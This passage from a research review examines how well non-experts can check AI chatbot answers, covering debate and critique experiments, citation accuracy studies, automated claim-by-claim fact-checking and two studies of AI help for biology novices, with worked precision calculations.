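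Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate how much a series of small checks can establish. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability q, and a person performs each check correctly with probability c. The chance that a false claim passes all n checks is at most:

(1 − c × (1 − q))^n

If q is 50% and c is 95%, five checks let through at most 4% of false claims. However, a true claim also has to pass all five, and a single mistake by the person can get it rejected. Even if the model answers every question adequately, the checks are only guaranteed to let through at least 77% of true claims (0.95⁵).

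The calculation requires a known value for q. Someone who checks a conference timetable against one of its 100 requirements, picked at random, knows that a faulty timetable has at least a 1% chance of failing each check. The homeowner has no such figure for a critique, because the model selects what to show her.

### Early experiments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the honest debater would tend to win. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues gave people model-written critiques of summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws*, the critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws.

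In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about texts that the judge could not see, and found that debate helped both people and weaker models choose the right answer. Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate generally beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

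### Experiments with human judges

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right on three of the four. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They answered, questioned the model freely, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

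Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by adopting every answer the model gave. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall (73% with them, 69% without). It did help on the questions the model got wrong, though that comparison was not planned in advance.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, a discernment of about 0.2. Even that figure may be too high, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what the model told them.

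Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. Imitating a participant who had held unusually long conversations gave the best result, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The longer exchanges may have given the model more chances to correct itself, but this was the best of 192 attempts, so luck may explain some of the gain.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of *krixa*. The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead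 a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each right answer, but this did not prevent the effect. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have become more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one of them.

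Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after a debate.

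*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements before and after seeing models argue about them. Claude Opus 4.5 served as both debater and consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

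The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group started below 50%, which left it more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. After the debate, people still chose correctly only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

Their confidence somewhat predicted whether they were right. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% of judgements after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A novice could therefore filter answers by her own confidence after a debate, but she would be that confident on only 28% of her questions.

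### Experiments with models as judges

If people judge arguments poorly, a novice could have another model judge them instead. Carro and colleagues tested this on the same topics. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time before seeing a debate and 90% of the time afterward. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% but fell to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%.

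The larger models had probably already learned most of the facts, so the debates gave them little new information. A novice would have done much better on these questions by asking GPT-5.2 directly than by reading a debate and deciding for herself.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a set-up closer to ordinary use. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting separately as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the strong model defended its solution and there was no critic.

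The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judges' macro-F1 scores by 7 to 16 percentage points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right and wrong solutions. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and later rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

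In the two pairs where critiques made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also did less of their own checking when they had a critique. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues therefore propose that critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this.

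Their results are also a reason not to rely on a chatbot's justification of its own answer. When the first model defended its solution without a critic, judges became more likely to accept it whether or not it was right.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what the judge could learn from the arguments. When Khan and colleagues hid the text from the judge, a debater could quote a passage that settled the question. In Rahman's experiment, the models could cite sources that the judges had not read. Arguments add less when the judge can see the whole problem, as in much of Kenton's work. The judge in Elasky's experiment could also see everything, but a critic could still save it work by pointing to an input that made a program fail.

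Another difference is how often the first answer was right. In Rahman's consultancy sessions, the consultant argued for the right position about half the time. Judges ended up accepting 84% of its right positions and 63% of its wrong ones, almost the same rates as in Recchia's first study. If there are two possible answers and the model is right with probability p, the judge's accuracy is:

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

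where r and w are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. For a consultant that is right half the time, this gives about 60%, well below the 70% that judges reached with debate. If the consultant were right 75% of the time, as in Recchia's studies, the same acceptance rates would give about 72%, and accepting everything it said would give 75%. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore come from assigning the consultant so many wrong answers. Carro and colleagues assigned positions too.

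Chatbots are now right more than half the time on most questions people ask them, so open consultancy is the fairer comparison for a novice. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any such method had beaten open consultancy.

### False objections

Rahman's data also show how people react to mistaken criticism. In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge's first answer was right and the consultant argued against it. The judge abandoned the right answer in 51% of these sessions. Sound objections persuaded judges more often. In another 83 sessions, the judge was wrong at first and the consultant argued for the right answer, and the judge switched to it in 75% of them.

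Suppose a chatbot answers 60 of the homeowner's 100 questions correctly, and a second model flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If she drops every flagged answer, she keeps 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a precision of 86%.

If she weighs the objections herself, and they persuade her at the rates in Rahman's experiment, she keeps 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, a precision of 77%. She restores six right answers that had been filtered out, but also eight wrong ones. The check then closes about half of the gap to the plumber instead of about three-quarters.

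A non-expert who can't test the objections may do better to treat the critic's verdict as a vote and ignore its reasons. The judges that gained from critique in Elasky's experiment in effect did something similar, since their scores ended up within three points of the critic's.

That advice depends on the critic raising few false objections. Elasky and colleagues note that critics in earlier studies invented problems. In their own tests, critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults, especially on the logic puzzles. A lack of objections is therefore weak reassurance, and weaker still if the critic shares the answering model's mistaken belief.

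### Pasting one chatbot's answer into another

A novice who pastes an answer into a second chatbot doesn't usually tell it which side to take, so it can agree or disagree, like the critic in Elasky's experiment. If she told it to argue against the answer, it would produce objections whether the answer was right or wrong, and she could judge the answer only by those arguments, not by the chatbot's verdict. A neutral question, such as "Is this right, and if not, where is the mistake?", keeps the verdict informative.

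Models' critiques vary greatly in how informative they are. In Elasky's experiment, the strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves but correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed solutions. The small models that Gorbett and Jana tested did barely better than guessing. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc had one model challenge another's answers to graduate-level science questions and other hard exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that went unrevised were more accurate than the rest.

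Programs and logic puzzles suit this method because a model can check an objection by working through an example. Elasky and colleagues did not test open-ended questions, so it is unknown whether critique works as well on questions about boilers or medicines.

The novice has also usually read the first answer before she asks for criticism, so she already has a belief to confirm. She could instead ask for the best case for each answer before finding out which one the model prefers. Recchia's first study gives some support for this, since reading both arguments helped people most when the model was wrong. But she needs to know the possible answers, which a multiple-choice question supplies but a question such as "Why is my boiler losing pressure?" does not.

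When two chatbots disagree, the homeowner can ask each to defend its answer. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, the models disagree on 28 of 100 questions, and one of them is right on 20 of those. If she reads their arguments and picks the right answer 70% of the time, as Rahman's judges did after a debate, she gets 74 right answers, compared with 70 from relying on one model. At the 58% Carro's participants reached, she gets 72.

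She could learn more by asking each model for a sign she can check that would show which answer is right. A chatbot's bare claim that the relief valve is not to blame doesn't help her choose between the two answers, but if it adds that a leaking valve would make the discharge pipe outside the house drip, she can go and look.

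## How far can a non-expert check an answer against published sources?

Looking at the discharge pipe can settle whether a relief valve leaks, but few answers come with a test that simple. For the rest, the homeowner can open the boiler's manual. Comparing an answer with a published source can catch an error that a model makes every time, which majority voting and semantic entropy cannot do. But it takes longer than the other checks and involves four separate questions:

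1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Is it reliable?
4. Does it apply to this case?

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, ask nearly the same questions about health information, but they treat reliability and applicability as one question. Separating them is useful because a novice can sometimes rely on someone else's judgement that a source is reliable, but a published source cannot cover all the details of her case.

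### Which questions need expertise

Suppose the chatbot tells the patient on warfarin that a few days of ibuprofen are safe, and cites a study in which ibuprofen did not change patients' clotting tests. Without knowing any pharmacology, she can search for the title to find out whether the study exists, and read the summary to confirm that the test results did not change.

She needs medical knowledge to judge whether the study is good evidence of safety. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining and make platelets less effective, and the standard blood test for warfarin detects neither effect, so she could still bleed even if the study is genuine and accurate. She also has to decide whether the study applies to her. If the participants were healthy and under 50, and she is 74 and once had a stomach ulcer, the result may not hold for her, but she may not know that an ulcer matters.

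A tenant who asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit can find the court ruling the chatbot cites and read the relevant passage. But a later ruling may have overturned that ruling, or it may bind only the courts of another state, and she may not think to check.

Even checking whether a cited source exists can matter a great deal. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone could have discovered that the citations were invented by searching for the cases.

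The patient can avoid judging reliability herself by choosing a source that experts have already approved, such as the leaflet in the warfarin box. This works well for common questions, but often no official document answers an unusual one, and she then has to judge the sources herself.

### Experiments with people who could use sources

Rein and colleagues published the GPQA science questions in 2023 and tried to make them "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would score 25%. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed.

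These people answered questions rather than checking a chatbot's answers, but the tasks are related because someone who could check answers well could test each of the four options in turn. Suppose she accepts the right option 60% of the time and each wrong one 40% of the time, then picks at random among those she accepted, or among all four if she accepted none. She would score about 35%. The non-experts' result therefore corresponds to a discernment of about 0.2. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had a similar discernment when they judged other questions from the model's explanation alone. The experts' 65% corresponds to a discernment of about 0.65.

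GPQA is close to a worst case for searching, since its questions were written to be hard to answer that way. GPQA Diamond, the subset that several of the voting experiments used, is more extreme because it includes only questions that both experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

Sources helped more in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them as misleading as possible. Participants who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% among those who also received ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and 74% among those who instead received ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Participants took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute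 with the explanation.

ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them. The table shows how participants did when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows what their discernment would have been if they had accepted ChatGPT's verdict whenever it matched their own.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Discernment |
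|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.30 |
| Passages only | 79% | 54% | 0.33 |

People were best at telling ChatGPT's correct verdicts from its wrong ones when they read the passages, and adding the explanation did not help. Filtering the verdicts by these readers' judgements would raise precision from 78% to 86%. An expert with the plumber's acceptance rates would raise it to 97%, so the passages give about 40% of the improvement an expert would. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences between groups are weak evidence.

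The test was also easy in one respect, because participants only had to decide whether the text supported the claim. A program had found the passages, which contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. Wikipedia was the standard of truth, so participants didn't have to judge whether the source was reliable or applied to their case. They still made mistakes on more than a quarter of the claims. ChatGPT judged the claims using the same passages, so a 2023 model was slightly better than people at reading them.

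People who do their own searching also have to judge reliability. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this with recent news stories in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, the study included 3,006 people, and those the researchers encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. Four repetitions gave consistent results. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality sites. Aslett and colleagues found that searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, so it didn't only mislead them.

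Recent news is hard to check because reliable outlets may not have examined a false story yet. The homeowner, by contrast, has the manufacturer's manual for the boiler. But in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, which covered settled subjects, people who spent 20 minutes researching each question were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer.

Experts can also struggle to check claims against the literature. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and four-fifths of the hidden claims contained planted errors. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

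The specialists did much better when AI checkers gave them evidence to assess. Whenever a checker disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, it submitted its reasons, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9%. Specialists made the final decision, so the result doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

### How often AI citations support their claims

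Chatbots that search the web usually provide citations, so the user doesn't have to look for a source. Most of the links work. Rao and colleagues tested more than 53,000 web addresses from ten models and research agents, which are systems that run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% had no record in a web archive and so had probably never existed.

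Dead links were often more common in medicine. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of the links in healthcare answers were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a simple program that tests links, the share of confirmed dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. A user can do much the same by clicking on each link.

Support for the claims is much less reliable. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, compared medical statements from seven models with the sources cited for them, 58,000 pairs in all. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something that the sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of individual statements, but they fully supported slightly more than half of the answers. If the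 unsupported statements were spread randomly, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, so they probably cluster in certain answers. A patient who finds one bad citation therefore has some reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters found similar problems in news answers when they evaluated more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a press release from the European Broadcasting Union, 31% of the responses had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's responses, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants.

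Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran newer models as research agents on 130 queries. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
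| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

As the limit on an agent's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of cited pages were on topic. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't support the claim.

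The method may understate support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every earlier sentence without a citation, including some that the citation may not have been intended to cover. A language model judged the claims and counted them as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain. The study also measured whether sources supported a claim, not whether the claim was true, so a novice who rejected every unsupported claim would lose some right answers that had bad citations.

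Citations also can't help someone who doesn't open them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes a lot of effort, seeing a citation may lead people not to check the source.

### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer about a boiler might contain twenty factual claims, most of them right. Software can check each claim separately. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes the usual method, which researchers developed in systems such as FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). A language model first splits the answer into short claims that make sense by themselves, for example by replacing "it" with "the relief valve". The program then compares each claim with evidence and combines the verdicts. Some systems accept the answer only if every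 claim passes.

That rule is strict for long answers. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with twenty true claims passes only 36% of the time. The homeowner would do better to use the verdict on each claim to decide which parts to trust.

Automated checkers do fairly well when given the evidence. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Wu and colleagues, found that an automated checker agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Checkers do better still on claims that a program can check by calculation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that compares financial claims with companies' filed figures. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

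Technical research reports are harder to check, because the checker has to find the evidence and may have to read whole papers. Huang and colleagues built an AI checker that reads the full report for context, searches for documents, and asks follow-up questions about each one. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on their test set. But AI checkers had helped revise the labels in that set, which may have favoured this kind of system.

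Splitting an answer into separate claims can also introduce errors. A claim may lose a condition, such as "in boilers with a separate filling loop", and become false. *SoK* describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because the added noise can outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or unrepresentative. A checker that only compares claims with their cited sources can't detect this, so the user still has to judge whether a source is reliable and applies to their question.

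### What claim-by-claim checking misses

A chatbot's instructions can fail even when every statement in them could match some manual. Suppose it explains how to raise a boiler's pressure with a filling loop, the hose and valves that let in mains water. If it doesn't say to close the valves afterwards, the pressure will keep rising. If it says to bleed the radiators after the refill instead of before, the pressure will drop again. The instructions would also fail if they combined a step for a separate filling loop with a step for a boiler that has a built-in filling key.

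Some checkers may not examine instructions at all. The prompt for the splitting step in *TriQua* (2026) tells the model to leave out advice and imperatives and keep only statements that could be shown to be true or false. A checker with this rule would ignore "Close both valves."

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested how well checkers detect when true statements are in the wrong order. They had a model split each summary of a book or television episode into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth story. In one example, the reordered story implied that a woman's evening out had provoked a man's violence, when the violence had come first.

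FActScore did no better than guessing at telling the correct summaries from the shuffled ones (AUROC 0.50). GPT-4o-mini, the model that FActScore used in this test, reached 0.64 when it compared the whole text with the source. Splitting the text into separate facts had removed the order of events, which was needed to tell the summaries apart. Zheng and colleagues designed a checker that compares the order of events as well as the facts, and it did better than the other methods that split the text.

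These were stories, and numbered instructions may be easier to compare. The homeowner can also go through the manual's steps and look for each one in the chatbot's answer, rather than the other way around. That would reveal a missing step and probably a wrong order, but it works only if one reliable document covers the whole job. If the chatbot has combined steps from several documents, no source contains the full list, and only someone who understands the process would notice that something is missing.

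Single statements can mislead in a similar way. *SoK* cites Chan and colleagues' observation that a claim can be logically sound and still misleading, because readers infer more from it than the evidence supports. "Ibuprofen did not change patients' clotting tests" matches the study in the earlier example, but a patient would be wrong to infer from it that the combination is safe.

### How independent is the source?

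A source is a useful check if it is likely to differ from the model when the model is wrong. Models learn from published text, so they can learn its mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested this with 817 questions. The best model at the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and many of its false answers repeated popular misconceptions. Models have improved greatly since then, but someone who looks up a common misconception online may still find many pages that agree with it.

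Shared misconceptions can greatly reduce precision. Suppose the chatbot gets 60 of the homeowner's 100 questions right, and 10 of its 40 errors are misconceptions that most websites share. After searching the web, she accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the ordinary errors and all 10 misconceptions. She keeps 54 right answers and 13 wrong ones, a precision of 81%. If all 40 errors were ordinary, her precision would be 93%, the same as the plumber's.

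The check is also less independent when the chatbot chooses the source, because it may cite the one study that agrees with its answer and omit five that don't. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* gives some idea of how much the choice matters. GPT-4o answered 60% of neurology questions correctly by itself and 87% when researchers supplied documents. A different model with web access answered 67% correctly. Part of the difference may come from the models, and the supplied documents may have closely matched the guidelines that the researchers used for marking. Still, a patient could try this by giving the chatbot the official leaflet and asking it to answer from that.

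Models also write some of the pages that a search returns. Someone may also publish what a chatbot told them, so the homeowner who checks their website finds the chatbot's mistake repeated. Peng and Feng warn that apparently separate AI answers may draw on the same sources or on material derived from them, though they note that direct evidence of this in health information is limited. The number of websites that agree is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. A manual, a statute or a leaflet is a better check, because the organisation behind it is responsible for its accuracy.

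In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers. Huang and colleagues note that a single difficult claim can take hours. At half an hour per answer, the homeowner would need 50 hours to check all 100 of her questions. Checking only the 28 on which two chatbots disagreed in the earlier example would take 14 hours.

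## What happened when novices could use these checks in biology studies?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one check at a time, on questions that take minutes to answer. Two studies from February 2026 come closer to how a determined novice would work, with hours or weeks to spend, several models to compare, and the web to search. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks*, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices difficult biology tasks on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, researchers at Active Site and elsewhere had novices work in a physical laboratory.

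Both teams compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet. Neither team required participants to take a majority vote, ask two models the same question or open a source, so any difference between the groups reflects both the models and whatever checking people chose to do.

### Eight sets of tasks on a computer

*LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* had 57 participants. Ten of them, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without models, usually on a single long task. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with models could choose among several,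 including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

After statistical adjustment, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

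The scores are low partly because of the marking. On three of the eight sets, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. If each question had five statements and a person guessed on each one independently, they would score about 3% on average. On one of these sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Under the same assumptions, those scores correspond to judging 55% and 77% of the statements correctly.

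Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the longest task, where novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant a key published paper for that task, and they suspect this is why the models helped less. If so, giving a novice the right source can help as much as giving her a chatbot. However, only about 15 people did the task.

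The researchers had expert scores for four sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, experts without models scored 22.2%. The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. The experts also answered the questions themselves instead of judging a model's answers, so the study doesn't measure the discernment gap.

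### Why did the models do better without their users?

On most sets, a standalone model, whose answers the researchers scored directly, did better than novices with models to help them. The table gives scores for four sets. The second and third figures for standalone models appear to be for the best single model.

| Test | Novices with models | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average model) |
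| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 11% (average model), 21% (best model) |

If the novices and the models answered the same questions, the novices must have missed almost half of the questions that the best model got right on the molecular biology test, and at least 30% of those it got right on LAB-Bench. They would have done better by identifying the best model and copying its answers.

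Some of this loss may come from bad filtering, with novices rejecting right answers. But they may also have asked unclear questions, as many people did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, or relied on a weaker model because they didn't know which was best. About a third of the messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to other models. We can't distinguish these causes using the scores alone.

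The researchers lean towards the first explanation. They report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and suggest that novices may rely on models too little. But people may defer more when a question is easy for the models and all the answers agree, in which case the deference didn't cause the better scores.

These results give some support to developers who test a model alone, because on most sets the standalone score did not understate what this group of novices achieved. But developers can't count on novices continuing to reject good answers, since accepting every answer takes no skill. Mythos 5 scored 56% by itself on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If the questions were comparable, a novice who copied its answers would score twice what novices with 2025 models did. That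 novice would still get 44% of the questions wrong, compared with 78% for experts without models.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the main case where novices improved on the models. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin because the study used only 18 questions from the exam. The novices' score of 27.8% would be five right answers, and the best model's 21.1% would be just under four.

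Unlike the models, which each answered from a single prompt, the novices also had up to four hours per question and could search the web. A few participants found questions from one exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that exam early. The novices' lead could therefore reflect useful checking against published sources, luck, or leaked questions.

### Did the novices check what the models told them?

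According to *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks*, 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These figures come from participants' written accounts of their work, which a language model sorted into categories. A participant counts as verifying if she mentioned it at least once, even if she worked on dozens of questions. The figures don't show which check she used, whether she did it properly, or whether it changed her answer.

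The percentages also don't fit the stated number of participants. No whole number of people out of 57 gives 83.1% or 51.9%, and some of the 57 never had models. Both figures fit a group of 77, where they would be 64 and 40 people. The figures for participants without models fit a group of 68. The researchers may have counted the same person once for each set of tasks, in which case the ten people who answered most of the question sets would have a large effect on the percentages.

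The language model also detected signs of independent research, such as web searches, at least once for 73% of participants with models and 99% of those without. So most people with chatbots still consulted other sources, though some seem to have relied on the chatbots alone.

It is less clear whether checking led people to correct mistakes. The researchers suggest that error correction may explain the benefit of models better than explanations or information gathering do. They estimate that access to models raised the share of responses showing a major correction by 37 percentage points (confidence interval 6 to 67). That estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw counts, in which only 17% of participants with models ever made such a correction, compared with 10% of those without. Participants rarely thought of models as error detectors, and only 12% of responses named error detection as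 the most useful help they got.

Participants also reported their confidence every half hour, and people with models were more confident throughout. When they claimed to be 100% confident, they averaged a score of about 45%, compared with about 35% for people without models. A novice with a model who acted only on answers she felt certain of would therefore have done better than the overall 17%, but she would still have been wrong more than half the time. The 45% and 17% aren't strictly comparable, because the 17% is an adjusted estimate, but they suggest that her certainty was a weak filter despite the time and tools she had for checking.

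On most sets, the scores of participants with models rose as they kept working, while the scores of those without models barely changed. Participants with models could have been finding and fixing errors, but they may also have just needed several prompts to get a complete answer, so the rise doesn't show that checking worked.

The people who answered most of the questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for being right. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to check carefully. Payment and feedback made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so more motivated novices might have performed closer to the standalone models.

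### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* required people to find the right answer and carry it out by hand, whereas the computer tasks required only the answer. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, but half came from biological fields, so some knew more than a novice in the sense used here.

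This group was better prepared to filter answers than the participants in the other study. Before random assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using language models, including how to reduce the harm from invented answers. Participants assigned to use models could switch among those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or use several at once. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The researchers don't report how often participants compared models or repeated a question.

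Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. Too few people succeeded to conclude much about whether models helped. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the 6.6% rate observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

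Other results pointed to a modest benefit. The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was on one core task, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

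After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit, though a benefit is more likely.

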